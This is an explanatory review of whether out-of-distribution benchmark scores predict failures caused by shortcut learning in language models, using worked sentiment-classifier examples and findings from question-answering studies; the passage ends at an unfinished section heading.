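# Whether out-of-distribution benchmarks predict failures caused by shortcuts in language models

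## What it means for an out-of-distribution score to predict a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a language model's score on it is usually the share it gets right. Traditionally, researchers collect one dataset, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This measures how well the model handles data like its training data, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model handles text from other sources. Researchers therefore also test models on out-of-distribution data, which are examples of the same task from a different source. A classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on restaurant reviews. Many people take a good out-of-distribution score as a sign that the model has learned the task itself and will hold up in real use.

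In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) call it a strong assumption that out-of-distribution scores predict failures caused by shortcuts. They found that, in question answering, model rankings on some popular test sets had little to do with how much the models relied on known misleading cues. How far the assumption holds depends on what the score is meant to predict and on what changed between the training data and the test.

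### The exclamation mark

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In its training data, the positive reviews happen to end in exclamation marks ("Definitely worth the watch!") and the negative ones don't ("Boring as hell."). The classifier could fit these data perfectly either by judging the opinion the reviewer expresses or by looking for the exclamation mark. The two rules give different labels to "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", and nothing in the training data favors judging the opinion. A test set split from the same data wouldn't distinguish the rules either, because exclamation marks go with praise there too.

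Data for a task are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source. A spurious feature is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in the task generally. For example, when a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, exclamation marks are a spurious feature if they go with positive reviews only in the training data. The opinion expressed is a stable feature, because its relation to the right answer holds wherever the task is done. A shortcut is a rule the model has learned that relies on a spurious feature, and shortcut reliance is how much accuracy the model loses on examples where the shortcut doesn't give the right answer. A deployment failure is an error in real use rather than on a test set, such as when a shop's complaints software classifies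 a furious customer as satisfied.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. This definition can't be used to check whether out-of-distribution (OOD) tests catch shortcuts, because it counts a rule as a shortcut only if it fails such tests. Defining a shortcut by the feature it relies on leaves that question open.

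"Spurious" also has several meanings. To a statistician, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that used the word in a causal sense. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious because it doesn't generalize, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53 because a human wouldn't use it (some papers gave several of these reasons). A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not another. For example, the moon's phase drives both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious to a statistician but still useful for making predictions.

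For predicting failures, the sense of "spurious" that matters is failure to generalize, and the definitions above use this sense. But as Bell and Wang point out, researchers rarely specify which other data a correlation should hold in, and no correlation holds in all possible data. So whether the exclamation mark is spurious depends on whose reviews the task includes.

### Ranking, forecasting and detecting

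Suppose the classifier labels 95% of reviews correctly when the exclamation mark (or its absence) points to the right answer, and 60% when it misleads. Its shortcut reliance is 35 percentage points. (Štefánik and colleagues express such drops relative to the starting accuracy, which would make it 37%.) If those two figures stay put from one source to the next, the overall accuracy on any collection of reviews depends only on m, the fraction in which the mark misleads:

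accuracy = 95 − 35m

Suppose a classifier that relies partly on exclamation marks scores 94.3% on an ID test where the marks mislead 2% of the time, and 91.5% on an OOD test where they mislead 10% of the time. At a complaints desk, where angry people use plenty of exclamation marks and the marks mislead half the time, it scores 77.5%. A second classifier that ignores punctuation and scores 90% everywhere would do worse on both tests but better at the complaints desk.

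Someone might use the OOD score to rank the two classifiers. The exclamation-mark classifier scores higher, 91.5% to 90%, but it is the wrong choice for the complaints desk. The other classifier is more accurate once the mark misleads in more than one review in seven. Someone using the score to forecast the error rate in use would expect 8.5%, but the rate at the complaints desk will be 22.5%. The score might also be used to detect this particular shortcut. The average isn't enough for that on its own, because a classifier with no shortcut and 91.5% accuracy on every kind of review would get the same score.

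A test can serve one of these uses and fail another. If every model scores ten points lower in deployment than on the test, the test ranks the models perfectly but overestimates every score. A challenge set, which is a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers, would expose the exclamation-mark rule at once, but the 60% score would be far too low as a forecast for almost any real inbox.

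*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes something like the first case in a 149-team industrial maintenance competition for AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools). On the planning track, the order of 20 teams on the public leaderboard agreed fairly well with their order on a hidden evaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. The public scores would therefore have helped a buyer choose among the teams, but would have led the buyer to expect too few errors. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 over 13 teams, but its uncertainty interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The hidden evaluation was also a test, so neither result directly shows how well public scores predict performance in real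 use.

### From the score to the forecast

Forecasting demands the most of a test. To get from a good OOD score to the belief that a model won't fail in use through a shortcut, four things have to be true:

1. The test set differs from the training data.
2. The difference breaks the link between the spurious feature and the right answer.
3. The score registers the break.
4. Deployment breaks the link in a similar way.

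*Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, traces the steps that machine learning papers generally rely on to connect a new method's test score to progress on real applications. It separates internal validity, whether the measurement is sound within its own benchmark, from external validity, whether the result carries over to other problems. A flawless measurement on an OOD set can still lack external validity.

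A dataset usually counts as OOD because its origin differs from that of the training data, but datasets of different origin can be much alike. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that the field has no formal definition of OOD text and no settled way to detect it, so almost any example can pass for OOD after a model has failed on it. OOD is even harder to define for large language models because their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes in huge amounts of internet text. What counts as OOD relative to that text is a question that He lists as open.

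Even if the OOD test data really do come from a different source, the exclamation mark may go with praise there too. Restaurant reviewers write about different things than film reviewers do, but they may also use exclamation marks when they praise something, and then the shortcut helps on the OOD test just as it did on the ID test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many widely used benchmarks have this defect, because their spurious correlations don't shift in a way that lowers the accuracy of models relying on them. The paper also works out conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious correlations.

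An average score can also hide a real failure. When the mark misleads in a tenth of the reviews, a 35-point drop in accuracy on those reviews lowers the overall score by only 3.5 points, and a model that is slightly better on the rest will make up the difference. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), pooling unlike examples in this way can by itself produce a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, which others have taken as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

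Even if an OOD test breaks the exclamation-mark rule and the score reflects this, the score can still mispredict failures in deployment if the complaints desk breaks the rule five times as often, or breaks another rule that nobody tested. Elangovan and colleagues borrow a remedy from clinical research, where investigators have to state which population a result is supposed to cover. They describe a model that searches biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein phosphorylates (chemically modifies) another. On its test set, 62.5% of the relations it reported were correct. When experts checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions on new abstracts, 6 were correct. A much simpler model that used surface patterns, such as the distance between the protein names, could reproduce most of its predictions. This suggests a shortcut, though they concede that the correlation doesn't prove the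 cause. Thirty predictions is also a small sample, and the test set was a random split of the original data, so the score that failed to predict performance on new abstracts was an in-distribution score. An OOD set with the same surface patterns might have predicted it no better.

Low scores are also ambiguous. When researchers construct examples to defeat a shortcut, they tend to introduce features that are new to the model. According to He, the resulting drop in score reflects both reliance on the shortcut and unfamiliarity with the new features.

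### Putting a number on prediction

In psychology, criterion validity is how well a test score agrees with the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and keeps the usual distinction between predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts later outcomes, and concurrent validity, which is how well it agrees with another, already validated measure taken under the same conditions. It also quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An OOD benchmark's validity therefore depends on the inference drawn from it, and the same benchmark can be valid for ranking but invalid for forecasting. The paper also lists practical hazards, including restricted range, where scores are so similar that they can't reveal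 a relation to the outcome. In the maintenance competition, for example, the 20 planning teams had only eight distinct public scores.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says a score has predictive validity if it predicts performance in real-world deployment. Few studies of shortcuts have deployment records to compare scores with. They mostly compare OOD scores with measured shortcut reliance or with results on other test sets. That is closer to testing concurrent validity, and it gives weaker evidence about how a model will perform in use.

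Incremental validity is how much a test improves a prediction beyond what a cheaper measure provides. Here the cheaper measure is the in-distribution (ID) score, which every developer already has. An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark may predict later failures well and still not be worth its cost if the ID score would have led to the same prediction.

The simplest measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It does not detect constant errors, so r can equal 1 even when every forecast is ten points too high. The rank correlation in the maintenance competition was Spearman's, which is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores.

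Kendall's τ (tau) also compares rankings, by counting pairs. Say an OOD benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, while a ranking from least to most reliant on a shortcut goes B, A, C, D. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings order five of them the same way and disagree about A and B, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. The τ of 0.67 here looks fairly high even though the benchmark ranks the wrong model first. It would be the same if the rankings disagreed about C and D instead, with the right model first. With only four models, τ can take seven values, so small differences in it mean little.

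Both measures can mislead when a third factor drives the two quantities, and in language models that factor is often size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that size predicts benchmark results so strongly that statistical estimates of a model's underlying capabilities tend to become proxies for its parameter count. Bigger models may do better on the ID test, on the OOD test and in deployment, and all three will then correlate even if the OOD test contributes nothing.

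Partial correlation is the correlation left between two measures after accounting for a third. Write x for the OOD score, y for accuracy in deployment and z for the ID score:

r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.80 between OOD score and deployment accuracy. If the ID score correlates at 0.90 with the OOD score and at 0.85 with deployment accuracy, the partial correlation between OOD score and deployment accuracy, controlling for ID score, is about 0.15. The ID score alone accounts for 72.3% of the variation in deployment accuracy, and adding the OOD score raises that to 72.9%. In this hypothetical case, the benchmark has high criterion validity but almost no incremental validity over the ID score.

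### The two tasks behind most of the evidence

Film reviews are good for illustration, but researchers have documented shortcuts most thoroughly in two other tasks. One is extractive question answering, in which a model marks the part of a passage that answers a question. Models are usually trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Štefánik and colleagues describe as still the default for most of the popular question-answering models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers run OOD tests on other question sets, such as TriviaQA, NewsQA or Natural Questions. Answers are often scored by exact match, which requires the marked words to be the reference answer and nothing more. One known shortcut is to choose a plausible answer that appears near words from the question. Given the passage "The bridge opened, after a delay in 1931 that nearly ruined its builders,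 in 1932" and the question of when the bridge opened, a model using this shortcut picks 1931 instead of 1932.

The other task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The standard training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). One shortcut is to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. If the premise is "I love dogs", this gives the right answer for "I don't love dogs" but the wrong one for "I don't love cats", which is neutral. Another shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", a pair from HANS, a challenge set built around this shortcut.

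Negation is a spurious feature, but He distinguishes it from irrelevant ones, such as a film's title in a review. A model should ignore the title, but it needs the word "not" to find the right answer, even though that word alone isn't enough to determine it. For example, "The bird is red" entails "The bird is not green", but removing "not" changes the right answer to "contradiction". Removing an exclamation mark from a review doesn't change the right answer.

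## Theory: which shifts can expose a shortcut

We can calculate how far the link between exclamation marks and praise has to weaken before an OOD test reveals a classifier that relies on it. Suppose two classifiers label reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The opinion classifier judges what the reviewer thinks and is right 80% of the time, wherever the reviews come from. The punctuation classifier answers "positive" if a review contains an exclamation mark and "negative" otherwise. That rule is right for 90% of reviews in the training data, so the punctuation classifier scores 90% on an ID test.

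Suppose the OOD test uses restaurant reviews, where the punctuation rule agrees with the right answer 85% of the time. The punctuation classifier still scores higher than the opinion classifier, 85% to 80%. Anyone who chooses by score will pick the classifier with the shortcut, even though the reviews come from a different source and the spurious link is weaker there. On a test set with 60% agreement, the punctuation classifier scores lower, 60% to 80%. The ranking flips at 80% agreement, which equals the opinion classifier's accuracy. At a complaints desk with 50% agreement, the punctuation classifier does no better than a coin toss, a failure that its 85% accuracy on restaurant reviews did not predict.

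Training only for accuracy will favor punctuation here, even if the model has access to both cues. If the cues' errors are independent, the cues disagree on 26 of every 100 training reviews. The mark is right in 18 and the opinion in 8, so the most accurate rule is to always follow the mark.

### Classifiers that use both cues

Most real classifiers combine cues, which makes a shortcut harder to expose. Suppose each cue is now a graded score instead of a yes or no. One score measures how favorable the wording is, and the other measures how excited the punctuation is. Each score has independent, bell-shaped noise. A cue's strength is the distance, in standard deviations, from the midpoint between positive and negative reviews to the average of either group. On its own, a cue of strength s is right a fraction Φ(s) of the time, where Φ(s) is the share of a bell curve below s. A cue that is right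 80% of the time has a strength of 0.84, and one that is right 90% of the time has a strength of 1.28.

The most accurate classifier on the training data adds the two scores, weighting each by its strength there. Write s for the strength of the wording, p for the strength of the punctuation in training, and q for its strength on the test set. Then

accuracy = Φ((s² + p·q) / √(s² + p²))

| How often punctuation agrees with the right answer | Opinion only | Punctuation only | Both cues |
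|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 80% | 90% | 93.7% |
| 85% | 80% | 85% | 90.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 87.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 67.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 27.1% |

The classifier that uses both cues scores lower than the opinion classifier only when agreement drops below about 67.5%, at which point the punctuation cue has lost almost two thirds of the strength it had in training. In this model, the spurious link must lose more than half its strength before the ranking flips, whatever the values of s and p. The classifier that uses the shortcut will therefore still score higher on an OOD set that weakens the link by less than half.

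### Harder tests and larger drops

Suppose the restaurant reviews are also harder to interpret, so that the opinion classifier's accuracy drops ten points, from 80% to 70%. With 85% agreement, the punctuation classifier's accuracy drops only five points, from 90% to 85%. Anyone who takes the larger drop as the sign of a shortcut will wrongly conclude that the opinion classifier is the one using it.

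Harder reviews also make the shortcut harder to detect. The punctuation classifier now outscores the opinion classifier when agreement is above 70%, instead of above 80%. At 75% agreement it wins, 75% to 70%, although it would have lost on easier reviews with the same punctuation. Splitting the test set by whether the exclamation mark agrees with the right answer exposes the shortcut, because the opinion classifier scores 70% on both parts while the punctuation classifier scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. But only someone who already suspects exclamation marks can make that split.

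*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) measures the difficulty of each test image with a confusion score, computed from a model's class probabilities. The OOD sets had higher average scores than the ID test set, and this shift toward confusing images was a major source of the drop in accuracy. But the score doesn't separate difficulty from shortcuts, because it depends on how much an image contains the correlations the network learned in training. Some of those correlations are spurious, such as the one between sea backgrounds and ships.

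Comparing many models gives a better clue to a shortcut than one model's drop in accuracy. In their work on aggregated scores, Salaudeen and colleagues found that, across models, ID accuracy had almost no correlation with accuracy on the OOD examples most often answered wrong. A harmful shortcut should make that correlation negative, because the models that best exploit the training data would then lose the most accuracy on OOD examples.

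### Well-specified test sets

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al.) generalizes the comparison between the two classifiers. An OOD test set is well-specified if the best model using spurious features scores lower on it than the best model using only stable features, where "best" means best on the training distribution. A model fitted to the OOD set could learn how the spurious features relate to the labels there and use that to score higher. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper, describes a misspecified benchmark as one where models that use all the correlations in their training data still generalize well.

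By this definition, the restaurant set with 85% agreement is misspecified and a set with 60% agreement is well-specified. A set with 75% agreement is also misspecified, because the classifier that uses both cues scores about 85% on it and beats the opinion classifier. This is easy to miss if the only shortcut tested is the classifier that looks only at punctuation, which does worse than the opinion classifier on this set.

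According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a shift qualifies if the correlation between the non-causal features and the label reverses out of distribution, or if its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. In the review example, the correlation reverses when agreement is below 50%, and the ratio is low enough when agreement is below 67.5%. The second threshold depends on how accurate the stable feature is. It would be about 71% if the opinion cue were right 95% of the time, and about 58% if the cue were right 60% of the time. The less accurate the stable feature is, the larger the shift needed to expose the shortcut, and tasks with a weak stable feature are also where a shortcut is most useful to a model.

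Researchers built Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green, to contain such a reversal. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes color and label as strongly correlated, with the correlation flipping from one environment (a separate collection of the data) to another. A developer can still miss the damage by averaging scores over several environments, because averages can hide worst-case performance, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) warn in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*. Their training method was only competitive with standard ones on average accuracy, but it beat them in the worst environment.

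*OoD Bench* calls the change in Colored MNIST correlation shift and distinguishes it from diversity shift, in which the test data contain features that the training data lacked. Restaurant reviews introduce diversity shift because their subject matter is new, but exclamation marks still go with praise. Much of the earlier research on OOD generalization used datasets dominated by diversity shift, so a collection of such datasets can look varied without breaking the correlation that a shortcut relies on.

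### Why a rising line is a warning

The theory also predicts how a group of models should score on a well-specified test set. Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, has a formal definition that Salaudeen and colleagues use. For some slope a and a small tolerance ε, every model has to satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε

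Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line rises if a is positive and falls (an inverse line) if a is negative.

Three versions of the graded classifier give punctuation no weight, half the best training weight, and the full weight. Their ID accuracies are 80%, 92.6% and 93.7%. On the restaurant set with 85% agreement they score 80%, 90.3% and 90.8%, so OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On a set with 50% agreement they score 80%, 74.8% and 67.8%, so OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Salaudeen and colleagues find more generally that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under the conditions that make a shift a reliable test of spurious features. They do find such a correlation in most of the leading benchmarks, so they suspect that those benchmarks are misspecified.

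A rising line is a good reason to suspect the test set, but it doesn't prove that the set is bad. The formal definition covers every possible model, while an experiment covers only the models somebody trained. Suppose three classifiers ignore punctuation and judge opinions with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. They would get those same scores on any set where the opinions are equally clear, so they would form a perfect rising line even on a well-specified set. If the models in a comparison differ mostly in how well they interpret text, and little in how much they rely on the shortcut, the line will rise whether or not the test set could have exposed the shortcut.

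*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) proves a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier and identifies which combinations of noisy data and irrelevant features make that error large. ID and OOD accuracy can then become negatively correlated. The result suggests that more training data won't necessarily fix this and may make it worse.

### When the assumptions fail

The result on well-specified test sets requires that both kinds of feature carry information about the right answer and that neither makes the other redundant. If the wording of reviews carried no information, the opinion classifier would be guessing, and a model using punctuation would be less accurate only where punctuation indicated the wrong answer more than half the time. Exposing the shortcut would then require reversing the link between punctuation and the right answer, not just weakening it. If instead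 the punctuation carried no information in training, there would be no shortcut to learn, and the two best models would be equally accurate on every test set.

Redundancy causes a subtler problem. If the wording were enough to determine the answer in every review, a model could reach perfect training accuracy with or without using the exclamation mark. Comparing the best possible models therefore doesn't determine whether training will produce one that uses the mark, even though the mark adds no information.

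### Why training picks up spurious features even in easy tasks

When the stable feature is imperfect, as in the review example, it is easy to explain why a model would also use the spurious one. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows in a simple model that measurement noise in causal features leads a predictor to put weight on non-causal ones. Noise in the non-causal features has the opposite effect.

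*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the stable features always determine the right answer and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the stable features given the label. The model receives the two kinds of feature separately, so it doesn't have to disentangle them. The paper's example is a classifier for cows and camels, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

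The simplest version of this task has only four kinds of example, one for each pairing of animal and background. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, ignores the background completely in this case, no matter how much more common some pairings are than others. But real classifiers do rely on backgrounds, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

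The geometric skew comes from the variety of real examples. As a training set grows, a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate all the examples by the stable features, probably because the set includes more rare and hard cases. A max-margin classifier keeps its weights as small as possible, and using the background lets it make them smaller. It can classify most examples by grass or sand and fit the few cows on sand and camels on grass with small weights on the animals' shape.

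Let R be the size of the weights needed to fit only the minority by shape, divided by the size needed to fit everyone that way. If the background takes the values −1 and +1, the weight w that the classifier puts on it satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ w ≤ 1/R − 1

If the minority is small, R might be 0.04, which makes w at least 0.6. Switching the background of an example that the classifier got right by a margin of 1 lowers that margin by 2w, or at least 1.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset, with R = 0.9, then w is at most 0.11. The same switch then lowers the margin by at most 0.22, and the classifier still gets the example right.

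The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it can arise even in the four-point task. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. At the start all examples count about equally, so if the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of them, the background's weight moves in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.8 when agreement is 90% and zero when it is 50%. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the model fits the data, and the background's relative influence fades only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence left at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000.

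The two skews normally occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with only the statistical one. They included every image twice, once with the spurious feature matching the label and once with it opposing the label, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. The duplicates added no distinct images to fit, so the geometry stayed the same. For both handwritten digits and small color photographs, neural networks trained on this dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced version.

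The proofs cover linear models, and most of the experiments use images. The authors expect other mechanisms in harder tasks and deep networks, so the formulas can't be used to estimate how much a language model will rely on a given cue. Given these results, however, a developer can't infer from an easy task or a near-perfect ID score that a model had no reason to learn a shortcut.

### Correlations that hold most of the time

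A reasonable objection to this is that a correlation that holds in nearly every setting where people use the model is useful, and calling it spurious is pedantic. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a version of this view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate, citing a 2022 paper by Wenzel and colleagues.

They reply that aggregate performance gives a narrow view of the harm. Occupation and gender, for example, are associated in much real-world data for historical reasons. A benchmark built from such data will contain the same association in its training and test sets. A model that relies on that association will still score well out of distribution, but it will do worse for people who don't fit the pattern.

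In the review example, suppose 90% of a company's messages are ordinary reviews, with 90% agreement, and the other 10% go to the complaints desk, with 50% agreement. Overall agreement is 86%, so the punctuation classifier is more accurate than the opinion classifier, which is right 80% of the time. If all errors matter equally, the objection is right and the company should use the shortcut. But the shortcut would misjudge half the messages at the complaints desk. If an error there does more than three times as much harm as an error elsewhere, the opinion classifier is the better choice. Choosing between the classifiers therefore requires knowing how much harm the exceptions cause, as well as how often the correlation holds.

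### Whether a reversed test set is realistic

A test set that reverses a correlation will expose the shortcut, but the reversal may not occur in deployment. It would in an example from Stanford HAI, in which researchers trained a model to recognize collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis needs the model for patients who don't have a tube yet, and the model could mistake their collapsed lungs for healthy ones because the tube is missing. A test set of untreated patients would match this use.

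An inbox where exclamation marks signal displeasure 90% of the time is harder to imagine, and choosing a model for it can reduce accuracy in more likely inboxes. The classifier that uses both cues scores 27.1% on this reversed set, but in an inbox with 80% agreement it would score 87.8%, against 80% for the opinion classifier. A company with that second inbox that chose by the reversed set would lose almost eight points of accuracy to guard against messages it never receives. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* argues more generally that predictors built for the average case lack robustness, while predictors built for the worst case are too conservative. It proposes aiming for good performance with high probability across the settings a model is likely to encounter.

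If the company knows the cue, it can check which case it is in by labeling a sample of its own messages and counting how often the punctuation agrees with the right answer. If they agree in 60% of 400 messages, the margin of error is about five points either way, which puts the inbox below the 67.5% agreement at which the opinion classifier becomes the better one.

Cues that nobody has thought of can't be counted this way, and they can also distort the test itself. In the formula for the graded classifier, every spurious cue adds its own p·q term. If exclamation marks no longer predict the label in an OOD set, but some unnoticed turn of phrase goes with praise more reliably than before, the score could stay about the same.

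## Comparisons across models: how out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy

Researchers have compared in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across thousands of trained models. In most of these comparisons, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and the ID score was often enough to predict the OOD score. The more closely the two scores move together, the less information the OOD score adds to the ID score. Models that follow this pattern may still rely on shortcuts.

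### Drawing the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on the same dataset, varying the architecture, the amount of data used, the random seed and other settings. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on an ID test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on an OOD test set on the vertical axis.

Both axes use the probit scale, which applies Φ⁻¹ to each accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. The reason for doing this is that accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a model with 90% ID accuracy scores 70% OOD, and each point of ID accuracy lost costs two points OOD. On ordinary axes, that line reaches 0% OOD at 55% ID and then goes negative. A line on the probit scale never leaves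 the possible range. It has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

If a is 0.9 and b is −0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy should score about 80% OOD, and a model with 99% should score about 96%. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every model is exactly on the line.

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it, R² was 0.997. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on images from later years, it was 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

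The pattern was weak on Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images in which the OOD images come from a hospital that the training data lacks. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The fit was also poor when the shift was random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R² was 0.881 for 66 models that had been pretrained on other images, but only 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch.

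### Question answering

All of those data are images. An earlier study of language models, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new test sets. The researchers built these sets by following SQuAD's original procedure closely and changing only the source of the passages. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

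| Source of the passages | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for humans (F1 points) | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.94 |

The models lost far more accuracy than the humans did on Reddit and Amazon, so harder questions can't fully explain the drop. Differences in the type of answer accounted for only two or three of the 14 points lost on Reddit. Yet the linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was almost as tight on Reddit as on Wikipedia. In-distribution accuracy can therefore predict out-of-distribution accuracy well even when models lose a lot of accuracy.

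A high R² is also compatible with a single model failing badly. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times passages and 40 points on exact match, where the average loss was under 6. Other versions of XLNet did not show such large drops. With over 100 models in the plot, one such failure barely affects R², but it would matter a great deal to someone who had chosen that model.

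SQuAD scores explain 94% of the variation in Amazon scores (R² = 0.94). The Amazon test can improve a prediction only through the remaining 6%, so its incremental validity over the whole collection is small. (For the same reason, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of ID performance before comparing OOD scores with one another.) But the collection includes models that are 18 points apart on SQuAD, and few people choose between models that different. The top two, XLNet and a variant called XLNet-123, scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon, so the OOD score was useful for choosing between them.

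Miller and colleagues also ran the models on AddSent, a challenge set that appends a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the right answer. For each question, the test tries up to five altered passages and counts the model's worst result. Better SQuAD models still generally coped better with distractors, but the models varied more in how they handled distractors than new kinds of text, and the SQuAD score predicted less of that variation, with a lower R² of 0.82.

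Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 OOD question sets, again with SQuAD as the ID set. The models had 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Among models fine-tuned on SQuAD, architecture made no difference to the line, and size had little effect on how far a model was from it. Two training methods meant to improve robustness also left models on the line. The methods may not work, or these test sets may not break the correlations that the methods guard against.

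The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Those that were only prompted, with or without a few worked examples, scored higher OOD than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best model prompted with examples did about as well OOD as the best SQuAD model, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Comparing the two by ID score would therefore have exaggerated the difference in their OOD performance. Awadalla and colleagues call the extra OOD performance effective robustness, and found that it shrank in GPT models as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

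Fine-tuning may teach models SQuAD's shortcuts, but it also teaches them harmless conventions, such as how long an answer should be. A prompted model that doesn't know those conventions will score lower on SQuAD than its reading ability warrants, and this alone would put it above the line.

The relationship between SQuAD and OOD scores also differed across the 15 test sets, which averaging over them hides. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains than on other test sets. On DROP, scores rose quickly only after models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

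### Other language tasks

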